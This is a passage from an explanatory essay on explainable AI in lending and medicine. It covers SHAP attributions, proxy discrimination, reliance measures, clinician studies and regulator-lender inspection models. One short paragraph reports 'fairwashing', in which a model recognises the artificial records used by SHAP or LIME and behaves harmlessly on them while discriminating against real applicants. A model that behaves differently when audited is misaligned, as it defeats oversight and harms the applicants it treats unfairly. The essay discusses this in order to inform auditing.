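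Conditional SHAP does take the population into account. For someone in group A with the favoured postcode, knowing only the group raises the expected approval rate from 0.5 to 0.9, and knowing the postcode as well raises it to 1. Averaging over both orders of adding the two features gives +0.2 for the group and +0.3 for the postcode. Members of group B receive −0.2 for their group. The difference between the groups' values is 0.4, half the true gap in approval rates, because SHAP divides the shared information between the two features. The conditional version reveals a problem that the standard version misses, but it also assigns a nonzero value to a feature that the formula never uses, so a lawyer looking for direct use of the protected feature would get the wrong answer.

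Real proxies can be harder to spot than a postcode. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features, each split evenly and independent of the other. Everyone whose two answers match belongs to group A, and everyone else belongs to group B. Neither feature alone helps predict a person's group, but the two together determine it. A model that approves only people whose answers match approves all of group A and none of group B. An auditor who checks whether each feature with a large attribution correlates with the group will find nothing, but comparing the groups' approval rates will show the gap.

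A company may also want the number to be low. SHAP and LIME test a model on artificial records, many of which are unlike any real applicant. A program can learn to recognise such records and apply a harmless rule to them while it discriminates against real people. Deck and colleagues discuss this and other forms of "fairwashing" and point out that people outside the company usually have to rely on whatever information its developers select.

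### What the approval rates can miss

Auditors may need to do more than count outcomes. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, that a model's reasoning can be unfair even when its outputs satisfy every standard fairness criterion.

For example, a lender's model might score men by their income and women by how many children they have. If both features predict repayment equally well, the approval rates and error rates can be identical for men and women. Many people would still object to the model. An attribution could reveal the difference in treatment, which those rates don't show, because the number of children would receive large values for women and zero for men.

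However, finding a fault this way is much easier than showing that there is none. One clear example of different treatment is enough to start an investigation, but low attributions for every suspicious feature do not show that a model doesn't discriminate, as the postcode example shows. Popoola and Sheppard also stress the drawbacks of using post-hoc methods to certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

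Counterfactual explanations can reveal another kind of inequality. Two groups may have the same approval rate, but refused members of one group may need 2,000 dollars more in savings to be approved, while those of the other need 10,000 more. Deck and colleagues note that conventional fairness measures do not reflect such differences in how much refused applicants must change to be approved. They warn that lenders can manipulate counterfactual explanations too.

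Counting also requires data that a lender may not have. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race or sex, so analysts often have to estimate group membership from names and addresses. An attribution that puts great weight on postcodes can help them decide where to look first, but they still need to estimate who lives there to know whether the weight matters.

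Deck and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims an explanation helps with fairness should specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the explanation helps and who benefits. They also question the usual definition of a fair procedure as one that ignores protected features. Research on justice in organisations includes other elements, such as consistency, accuracy and a way to correct mistakes. An appeals process could do more to correct mistakes than any attribution.

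### An experiment with protected and proxy features

*Discrimination Exposed?* (2025) examines how well explanations expose discrimination, which also depends on who reads them. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues asked 350 lay people in the United States to predict whether borrowers on the lending website Prosper would repay their loans on time.

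The loans were real, but the researchers assigned an invented sex to each borrower, so that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women had repaid. They trained simple models on these data. For 119 participants, the model and the records included the borrower's sex. For the other 231, they included a university instead, with a women's college as the proxy for being a woman.

Each participant first judged ten applications with the model's prediction beside them. The model predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, which is a parity ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction. Nobody had yet mentioned fairness to the participants. The table gives the difference the charts made in this first round.

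| Effect of showing explanations | Model used sex | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the model was fair, on a five-point scale | −0.89 | No significant change |
| Share of women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Share of men accepted | No significant change | No significant change |
| Parity ratio of the participants' decisions | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

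Participants noticed the unfairness when the chart showed that sex counted, but generally not when it showed a university that stood in for sex. In both cases they accepted fewer women than participants who saw no chart, so even those who recognised the bias became more likely to follow it. The written comments suggest how this happened with the proxy. One participant who saw a negative bar beside a women's college wrote, "The applicant didn't go to a good college".

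The researchers measured the gain in accuracy against their own altered data, in which women repaid less often. Anyone who followed the model more closely therefore made decisions that were both more accurate and less equal. The experiment can't show that explanations would make decisions about real women more accurate.

After the first round, all participants learned that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned which colleges had mostly women students. Everyone then judged ten more applications. Among people who saw both the universities and the charts, learning both facts raised the parity ratio by 0.16 and the share of women accepted by 10 percentage points. Among people who saw the universities but not the charts, learning the same facts lowered their ratings of the model's fairness but did not significantly change the parity of their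 decisions.

Much of the improvement seen with explanations and disclosure together only reversed the earlier harm. Goyal and colleagues also found that people who had received both were better at recognising the bias than people who had received neither, but did not make significantly more equal decisions. Every participant received some disclosure between the rounds, so practice may also explain part of the change.

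The participants were not loan officers, and ten decisions are a small sample for measuring any one person's parity. The results still agree with other work. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations changed how fair people thought a model was, and that these impressions were related to how often people followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help people tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. Goyal and colleagues report that participants in that study overrode the model more often when they thought it unfair, even when this made the decisions less fair.

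In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, the sentence about the four-fifths rule was the most useful information for someone who only wanted to know whether the loan model was biased. The researchers could write that sentence because they had counted the approvals.

### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

The CFPB's amendment of April 2026 changed which of these facts matters under US credit law. Before then, Regulation B recognised an effects test, under which a lender could break the law without intending to discriminate. If a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harmed a protected group, the lender needed a legitimate business reason for it. Even a legitimate reason was not enough if another policy could reasonably have served the same purpose with less unequal effects.

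This criterion applied largely to outcomes. An analyst would compare approval rates and look for another model that predicted repayment about as well but had a smaller gap. The lender with the favoured postcode would have had to justify a gap of 80 points, and could not have done so by citing a SHAP value of zero for the group.

With the effects test gone, what remains in the regulation is the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Part of that ban is easy to formalise. If g and g′ are two values of the protected feature and x is the rest of an applicant's data, the decision must satisfy

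$$c(x,g)=c(x,g')\quad\text{for all }x,g,g'$$

Any model that does not receive the protected feature satisfies this condition, so the postcode model passes despite its unequal outcomes. A credit model built like the employer's corrected test would fail despite its equal outcomes, as it would have before the amendment. Attribution to the protected feature is therefore closer to the legal criterion than it used to be, but it provides little information beyond a list of the model's inputs.

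The harder part of the ban concerns intentions. A lender that chose postcodes to exclude group B would still be treating people differently because of their group. Another lender might use an identical formula because postcodes predicted repayment in its records. No attribution, counterfactual or approval rate can distinguish the two lenders, because their decision functions are the same. An applicant's lawyer would need evidence about how the lender developed the model, such as internal messages or the alternatives it rejected. A large gap in approval rates might still help raise suspicion, but under the regulation it would no longer be enough to make the lender justify its policy.

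Outcomes still matter in some places after the change. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself has not changed, and US courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in 2015. EU law still prohibits indirect discrimination unless the rule that causes it has an objective justification. A bank that lends in both the US and the EU may therefore need to compare approval rates between groups of its European customers, even where Regulation B no longer gives it a reason to do so for its American customers.

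## A doctor deciding whether to rely on a prediction

A doctor usually has one patient to decide about, whereas an inquiry into discrimination is about how a model treats groups of people. Suppose a model gives a 43-year-old a low score for chronic heart disease, but the doctor suspects the patient has it. The doctor then has to decide whether to rely on the score for this patient.

Knowing that the model is right for 85 per cent of patients helps, but the doctor also wants to know whether this patient is among the other 15 per cent. A good explanation would lead the doctor to follow the prediction when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act similarly aims for appropriate use of a system's output. Many researchers have instead measured whether explanations make people trust a model more.

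### Trust, reliance and being right to rely

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and point out that people's trust in a model may not match their reliance on it. A doctor may distrust a model and have to use it anyway, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them. Reliance is appropriate only if the doctor follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Neither a questionnaire about trust nor a count of how often the doctor agrees with the model can show whether the doctor does this.

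*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in a model as believing that it will keep to some contract and accepting the risk that it won't. The contract might be that the model diagnoses patients correctly, or that it does not discriminate. A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, and trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it.

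A team with a large budget may build both an accurate model and an attractive interface. If a doctor trusts the model because of its interface, that trust is unwarranted even though the model is accurate, because the doctor would trust a bad model with the same interface just as much. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse, and measuring their trust again. The change shows how much of the trust was warranted.

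They describe two sources of warranted trust, the model's record and its reasoning. A doctor might trust a model for its record much as a patient might trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. An explanation can create warranted trust in the model's reasoning, but only if the doctor understands how the model really reached its result and already has some idea of what good reasoning about the problem looks like.

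Explanations can make even an inaccurate model useful. Suppose a model is right for 90 per cent of patients under 60 and 10 per cent of older patients, and the two groups are equally large. Its overall accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin. But a doctor who learns of this pattern can follow the model for younger patients and ignore it for older ones. Jacovi and colleagues conclude from a similar example that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

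Warranted trust is close to what the doctor needs, but the test for it measures trust in the model as a whole rather than in a single prediction. A doctor with fully warranted trust in a 90 per cent accurate model may still follow it every time it is wrong.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

To measure reliance case by case, most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people to decide, showed them the model's advice, and then let them change their minds. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the doctor first disagrees with the model, exactly one of them is right. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for these disagreements in 2023, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

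$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{doctor switches to the correct advice}}{\text{model right, doctor wrong at first}}\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{\text{doctor keeps the correct answer}}{\text{model wrong, doctor right at first}}$$

A low RAIR means the doctor rejects too many correct outputs, and a low RSR means the doctor follows too many wrong ones.

Suppose a doctor and a model assess the same 100 patients. At first, both are right in 55 cases and both are wrong in 5. Only the model is right in 25, and only the doctor is right in 15. The doctor changes an answer only when the model disagrees. The table compares what might happen with and without an explanation.

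| | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor switches when the model is right | 15 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Doctor stands firm when the model is wrong | 10 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Final decisions that agree with the model | 80 | 96 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 80 |

With the explanation, the doctor rejects 8 fewer correct outputs but follows 8 more wrong ones. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the explanation had no effect, because the two changes cancel out, and might call it a success after seeing that agreement rose.

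These measures don't show whether a mistake was reasonable. The model is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements, so a doctor who can't tell the good advice from the bad does best to follow it every time. This doctor's RSR would be zero, even though the doctor lacked the information to do better. The measures also count a missed case of heart disease and an unnecessary test as equally bad, unless the researcher weights the two errors differently.

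RAIR and RSR also leave out cases where the doctor's first judgment and the model's prediction are both wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that lay people who had misjudged a radiology report sometimes corrected themselves after seeing the explanation of an incorrect prediction. The explanation seems to have made them think again.

### A heart-disease score and the patient's age

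In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues consider a doctor who uses SHAP to decide whether to rely on a heart-disease model. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22, which means that age lowers the patient's score compared with the average. The doctor might want to know whether the model treats age sensibly, but can learn little about that from one value. In one of their models, the 50 patients most similar to this one included people of nearly the same age, some with positive SHAP values for age and others with negative ones.

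Doctors can get a fuller picture from a dependence plot, which shows the SHAP values of many patients against their ages. In Günther and colleagues' plot, the values around age 43 mostly lie between −0.3 and −0.1, and the value for a 53-year-old is about zero. These values don't imply that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53, or that predicted risk rises with age in general, though a doctor may conclude either one.

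A small invented model shows why. It uses only the patient's age, 43 or 53, and whether exercise brings on chest pain (angina). The four kinds of patient are equally common, and their average predicted risk is 50 per cent. The SHAP values are in percentage points.

| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value for age | SHAP value for angina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43, no angina | 10% | −17.5 | −22.5 |
| 53, no angina | 60% | +17.5 | −7.5 |
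| 43, angina | 70% | −2.5 | +22.5 |
| 53, angina | 60% | +2.5 | +7.5 |

The SHAP value for age is higher at 53 than at 43 for patients with or without angina. Yet for patients with angina, the predicted risk falls from 70 to 60 per cent between those ages. Their SHAP value for age rises by 5 points while their value for angina falls by 15, and a plot for age doesn't show that fall. The value for age rises because SHAP averages over the order in which features are added. Half of the value comes from comparing ages across all patients, which includes the steep rise in predicted risk among those without angina.

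The problem disappears if the model is additive:

$$f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

If the model is additive, each SHAP value depends only on its own feature, so changing the patient's age doesn't change the other values, and the plot shows exactly how the prediction changes. The converse also holds, because SHAP values always add up to the prediction minus a constant. If each value depends only on its own feature, the model must be additive.

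Few useful models are perfectly additive, so Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version for a limited region U around the patient. They measure how much each SHAP value still varies among patients who share the same value of that feature. If this variance is on average at most ε for every feature, there is an additive model g that is close to f:

$$\mathbb{E}_{U}\left[\mathrm{Var}\left(\Phi_j(X)\mid X_j\right)\right]\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all }j\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{U}\left[(f(X)-g(X))^2\right]\le d^2\varepsilon$$

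In the invented model, the two SHAP values at each age are 15 points apart, so their variance is 7.5² = 56.25. The variance for angina is the same. With two features, the theorem limits the mean squared error to 4 × 56.25 = 225, or a typical error of 15 points. The additive model in the proof, which uses the average SHAP value at each age and for each angina status, is off by exactly 15 points on all four predictions. So if the plot shows a wide vertical spread of values at the same age, a doctor should be wary of reading it as a curve of predicted risk.

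The SHAP card does this check for the doctor. A program recalculates the score at other ages for each of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, holding everything else fixed. Two dotted lines on the plot mark the largest and smallest resulting changes. If the lines are close together, the plot roughly shows how age affects the score for patients like this one. In the invented model, the lines would be far apart because ten more years can raise the risk by 50 points or lower it by 10.

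Günther and colleagues obtained both outcomes from a single model. The lines were close together in one patient's neighbourhood and far apart in another's, where the SHAP values rose with age although the patient's predicted risk fell. The second patient's doctor would not have learned of this mismatch from a general statement that the model is "roughly additive".

The card corrects a false belief about the model, but the doctor still has to decide whether the model is right. Checking that the predicted risk rises with age, as one would expect, isn't enough, because the score may be wrong for other reasons. A predicted risk that falls with age could also be sensible, since a model may use age to correct another measurement, such as blood pressure.

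### A persuasive display

Explanations can also raise trust without giving people any useful information about the model. Correll, Havens and Nourani tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026). They used a deliberately bad model that predicts that every Black man will fail the US bar exam and everyone else will pass. Because most people pass, the model is right 93.7 per cent of the time, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8 per cent of the time.

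The researchers randomly assigned 83 online participants to one of three displays, and each participant judged eight candidates. The simplest display showed who had developed the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction. The second added accuracy statistics. The third also had charts comparing the candidate's grades and other features with everyone else's, and short profiles of similar candidates. All this information was accurate, but none of it showed that the model used only race and gender.

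Participants who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for the other two groups combined. They also followed 89.3 per cent of its wrong outputs, compared with 75.3 per cent for the others. Their average trust rating was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the simplest display. Twelve of the 28 people who saw the simplest display mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule.

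The model was the same for everyone, so its quality can't explain the difference in trust. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the extra trust was unwarranted.

The experiment shows that people can mistake a large amount of information for a good reason to rely on a model. Correll and colleagues chose details that would mislead and deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have pointed to race and gender, so we can't conclude that SHAP would have failed here. The participants were also lay people with little to lose, and a doctor who is responsible for a patient may be more careful.

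### Studies with clinicians

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated foetal age from ultrasound images. They assessed 65 images in each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and then with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data, roughly as a clinician might say that a foetus looks like one they saw at 30 weeks.

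| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if the clinician relied on the model when its estimate was better than their own, or did not rely on it when its estimate was worse. None of the changes between the second and third stages was statistically significant. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

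Individual clinicians also differed widely from the average. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent after the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as their experience, predicted who would benefit.

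Participants' confidence rose slightly with the explanations, but their trust in the model, if anything, fell. Some found the explanations confusing or noticed that the model did not judge images as they did. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so clinicians would have done better on average by copying it. Relying on the model too little was a bigger problem than relying on it too much, whereas "Trust Junk" might lead one to expect the reverse. However, sonographers normally take measurements and are not trained to estimate a foetus's age by eye.

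Explanations did help in a larger study of skin cancer. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists each diagnose 16 images as melanomas or harmless moles. With the model's diagnosis alone, their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and moles, was 79.9 per cent. It rose to 82.7 per cent, a statistically significant improvement, when the system also named the visual signs behind its diagnosis and marked where they were.

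Performance improved for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Each dermatologist saw only 16 images, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. They saw the same images in both phases, and the explanations always came in the second, so practice may account for part of the gain.

Still, these explanations may have worked because the researchers had trained the system on dermatologists' own annotations, so it described features that its users already look for and can check in the image. This fits Jacovi and colleagues' view that trust based on reasoning requires users to have some idea of what good reasoning looks like.

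A review of 51 medical imaging studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), gives this idea some support. In several of the studies, explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Attributions such as heatmaps were more often associated with better opinions, while their effect on decisions was less clear. The reviewers call this kind of research methodologically fragile, so the comparison between types of explanation is tentative.

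Clinicians seem to like explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, attributions, counterfactuals and rules all increased clinicians' reported trust and understanding. Most of the cardiovascular specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought SHAP gave a good quick overview and wanted counterfactuals for uncertain cases. These preferences may help a hospital choose a display its staff will use, but they don't show that staff will know when to overrule the model.

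### How much a decision could improve

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. The researcher lists the possible actions, the possible states of the world and the value of each action in each state. In their medical example, a biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary biopsy is worth 0, and doing no biopsy is worth a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. If the probability of disease is p, the expected value of a biopsy is p, so the doctor should order one if p is above 0.5.

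Suppose 40 per cent of patients have the disease. Without further information, the best policy is to order no biopsies, which is worth 0.5 per patient. Now suppose a scan divides the patients into two equal groups with risks of 70 and 10 per cent. An ideal decision-maker would order biopsies only for the first group, and the average value would be (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6. Guo and colleagues then distinguish three quantities:

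- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the information about each patient. Here it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.
- The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that doctors' unaided decisions do not already contain. If an ideal reasoner who saw only those decisions could reach 0.58, it is 0.02.
- The behavioural value is the change in the average result when real doctors receive the explanation, which researchers measure in a randomised experiment.

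The first two don't depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner who has the patient's data and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from that same information. An explanation can therefore only help people who use the information imperfectly, as every doctor does, and it can't help them do better than the ideal reasoner. If the best possible use of the scan gives an average of no more than 0.6, no explanation can raise the average above that. When doctors have information that the model lacks, the limit has to account for that information too.

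Researchers can estimate the first two quantities before they show anyone an explanation, and so avoid experiments that are unlikely to find a benefit. Guo and colleagues showed this by reanalysing two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and did poorly without help. Heatmaps of important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the explanations added little information to their own judgements. The effects on accuracy in that study ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

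The first study also included heatmaps that highlighted words at random, and these raised accuracy by 7 points. The difference between real and random heatmaps was small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates. Much of the benefit may therefore not have come from what the heatmaps revealed about the model. An experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation could not detect this.

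Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people make decisions only if they let people verify the advice. The skin cancer study fits this view, since dermatologists could look for the signs the system named. Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that an explanation can also help indirectly. For example, a warning that the model is often unreliable does not let a doctor verify anything about the patient, but it may lead the doctor to make better use of what they already know.

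The behavioural value is the criterion for explanations that comes closest to the doctor's need in this case, but it is expensive to measure and requires someone to decide how bad a missed disease is compared with an unnecessary biopsy. Patients and hospitals may disagree about that. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for a range of possible values. An average can also hide harm, for example if half the doctors improved and the other half got worse.

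### Validating the model instead

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that hospitals should rely less on explanations and more on validation, meaning thorough tests of the model on patients from the hospitals that supplied its data and from other hospitals. Nicolson and colleagues quote them as calling validation "a more direct means" to the goals people pursue through explainability. They object to explanations partly because users have to decide for themselves what an explanation means, as the rising plot for age illustrates.

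The experimental evidence mostly supports their view. Guo and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis in which adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with AI. In the ultrasound study, most of the improvement came from the model's estimates, and a hospital could have established the model's accuracy without explaining any of them.

One reply is that validation depends on the quality of the test. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the test data must resemble future patients, the recorded outcomes must be correct, and the test score must measure what users care about. The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk would have passed a test on past records, and finding the fault required examining the model's reasoning. This is a strong argument for explaining models to developers and doctors before a hospital adopts them, but a weaker one for showing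 an explanation beside every prediction.

Validation also produces averages, while the doctor has to decide about one patient. Testing the model separately on younger and older patients, or on those with and without angina, gives averages for patients more like this one. Calibration also helps, by ensuring that about 20 per cent of the patients given a 20 per cent risk have the disease. The doctor still can't tell from either, or from most explanations, whether this patient is an exception. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* that a persuasive explanation may provide little evidence that a prediction is dependable.

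Even good information about reliability may not change what people do. Raees and Papangelis report that displaying a model's uncertainty had no effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did explanations based on features or examples. They report better results for second opinions and for cognitive forcing, which means designing the task so that people have to think before they accept advice. For example, a hospital could have doctors record their own diagnosis before the score appears. However, the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people.

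## A regulator inspecting a lender's model

A financial regulator and a lender may want different things from a credit model, whereas a hospital and the company that supplies its diagnostic model mostly both want correct diagnoses. The regulator might worry that the credit model will expose the lender to too much risk in a recession or turn away too many minority applicants, while the lender wants the model that best predicts repayment overall. The regulator also has to judge the model from outside, because the model, with its hundreds of inputs, is too complex for anyone to read, and the lender may want to keep it secret.

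In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) work out what a regulator in this position should ask to see. They compare three policies: allowing only simple models, inspecting a summary that loses as little information as possible, and inspecting a targeted explanation, which is a summary built to show one suspected problem.

### Who chooses the model and what the regulator sees

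Blattner and colleagues treat the inspection as a game between the two sides:

1. The regulator picks a few variables, such as past defaults, and sets a rule for how the model's scores may depend on them on average.
2. The lender studies its data and builds the model it likes best among those that obey the rule.
3. The regulator checks a summary of the model, which is a linear regression of its scores on the chosen variables, and sees nothing else.

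The lender wants the smallest average squared error in predicting repayment. If the regulator differs only in caring about a different mix of people, there is no conflict, because a flexible model can give every kind of person their best prediction. A simple model can't, so requiring one would create a conflict. The two sides also disagree when they want different scores for the same person, for example if the regulator cares about repayment in a recession or wants a smaller gap between the average scores of two groups.

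The lender's best response has a simple form. Let x_S be the variables in the summary, including a constant, and let β_L and β_R be the regression coefficients for the two preferred models. The lender then chooses

$$\hat f(x)=\underbrace{x_S^\top\beta_R}_{\text{set by the regulator}}+\underbrace{f_L(x)-x_S^\top\beta_L}_{\text{left to the lender}}$$

The regulator gets its way on everything in the summary, and the lender keeps its own preferences on everything else.

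### How the most faithful summary can miss the problem

One of Blattner and colleagues' examples has two yes-or-no variables: whether an applicant has defaulted before and whether they have a home-equity line (credit secured on their house). Having the line is a good sign when the economy is strong and a bad sign when it is weak.

In an example with invented numbers, half of all applicants have defaulted before, 30 per cent have a home-equity line, and the two are unrelated. Each applicant's score is their predicted chance of repayment, in per cent. In the lender's preferred model, a past default lowers the score by 20 points and a home-equity line raises it by 20. The regulator, thinking of a recession, agrees about past defaults but wants a home-equity line to lower the score by 10.

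Suppose the summary has room for only one variable. Past default accounts for 54 per cent of the variance in the lender's scores and the home-equity line for 46 per cent, so a summary based on past default loses less information. It shows an average score of 76 for people without a past default and 56 for people with one. The regulator requires averages of 67 and 47 because those are the averages in its preferred model. The lender can comply by lowering every score by 9.

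| Applicant | Share of applicants | Lender's preferred score | Regulator's preferred score | Score under a rule on past default | Score under a rule on home-equity lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 35% | 70 | 70 | 61 | 70 |
| Home-equity line only | 15% | 90 | 60 | 81 | 60 |
| Past default only | 35% | 50 | 50 | 41 | 50 |
| Both | 15% | 70 | 40 | 61 | 40 |

If the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 65, then under the rule on past default it now approves only people with a home-equity line and no past default, whom the regulator would refuse. It refuses people with neither a home-equity line nor a past default, the only group the regulator would approve. This happens even though the summary was accurate and the lender obeyed the rule, because a home-equity line still adds 20 points.

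A summary based on home-equity lines captures less of the model, but it shows average scores of 80 for people with a line and 60 for people without one. The regulator wants 50 and 60, so the lender has to take 30 points off everyone with a line, which gives the regulator exactly the scores it wanted. The summary leaves out past default, but this does no harm because the lender and the regulator agree about it.

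Blattner and colleagues prove the general rule that when the lender and the regulator want different scores for the same people, the best summary uses the variables that best explain the difference f_L − f_R, rather than those that best explain the model. If the concern is a gap between groups, these are the variables that best predict which group someone belongs to.

### When a simple model is better

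The regulator could instead require a model simple enough to see in full. It would then control the whole model but lose the benefit of every variable left out. Blattner and colleagues show that allowing a complex model and inspecting a summary is better for the regulator exactly when

$$\min_{\beta}\mathbb{E}\left[(f_L(x)-f_R(x)-x_S^\top\beta)^2\right]<\min_{\beta}\mathbb{E}\left[(f_R(x)-x_T^\top\beta)^2\right]$$

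where x_T are the variables allowed in the simple model. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses, and the right side is the part of the regulator's own preferred model that a simple model can't reproduce.

In the invented example, a simple model that uses only past default gives everyone a score of 67 or 47. Its average squared distance from the regulator's preferred scores is 21. The complex model's distance is 189 with a rule on past default and 0 with a rule on home-equity lines. So the regulator should allow the complex model if it inspects the right summary, and ban it if the only summary available is the one that loses the least information.

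### The comparison on credit data

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 US credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model, made of many decision trees, used 518 variables to predict whether each person would repay over the next two years. The simple models and the summaries were linear regressions on five variables. The researchers used names and addresses to estimate who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and the model did not receive this information.

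In one test, the regulator wanted a smaller gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants. The lender approved all applicants whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 85 per cent. Each gap below is the majority's figure minus the minority's, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average scores | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no rule | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
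| Complex, rule on the general summary | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, rule on the targeted explanation | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |

The targeted explanation nearly eliminated the gap in approval rates, and the model still predicted repayment better than either simple model. But the general summary had already removed most of the gap, so targeting reduced it much less than having a rule at all. The regulator's simple model had a slightly smaller gap in average scores than the targeted one.

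The variables differed as expected. The general summary relied mainly on records of late payments and debt collection. The targeted explanation used two of the same variables but added others about access to credit and use of it, such as a person's average card limit. In the lender's preferred model, a high limit counted in people's favour, and the regulator's rule removed that advantage.

In the other test, the regulator cared only about a recession. The researchers had no recession data for these borrowers, so they added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently refused a card, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in a recession. The squared error in a recession was 0.1778 without a rule, 0.1564 with the general summary and 0.1555 with the targeted explanation. Targeting made almost no difference because the variables that predict default in general also identify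 most of the people at risk in a recession.

Blattner and colleagues conclude that complex models under a suitable rule are better for both the lender and the regulator than simple ones. In the recession test, this depends on which simple model is used for comparison. The lender weights good times at 80 per cent and bad times at 20 per cent. With these weights, the targeted model's error is about 0.131, which is lower than the 0.142 of the simple model the regulator would choose but higher than the 0.123 of the simple model the lender would choose.

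Five variables is also a strict definition of "simple". On the same data, a linear model with all the variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the decision trees' 0.0934. A formula using only a commercial credit score had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model under the targeted rule. Neither alternative is fully transparent, since the linear model has hundreds of coefficients and the formula depends on someone else's score. Still, the simple model's extra error in this comparison partly reflects the five-variable limit, although Blattner and colleagues report similar results with larger numbers of variables.

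### Knowing what to look for

A targeted explanation only works if the regulator already suspects the right problem. A regulator who inspected only the home-equity line would not learn that the model overrated people with unstable jobs, and the lender could still score them as it liked. A general summary is less useful for any particular concern, but it may reveal something nobody thought to ask about.

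The regulator also needs to know what the summary should look like, though it doesn't have to build its own preferred model to find out. In the recession example, it only needs to know that 50 per cent of people with a home-equity line, and 60 per cent of those without one, would repay in a recession. But those figures have to come from an earlier recession or from an assumption, as they did in the experiment.

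If the concern is unequal approval rates, a regulator who knows which group each applicant belongs to can count each group's approvals, as in an ordinary fairness audit. The case for a targeted explanation is stronger when the concern is recession risk, because the outcomes that matter haven't happened yet. Blattner and colleagues add that penalties for bad outcomes come late, and that it's hard to tell from those outcomes whether a lender was reckless or unlucky, so they would combine such penalties with inspections before a lender uses the model.

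### Checking that the account is true

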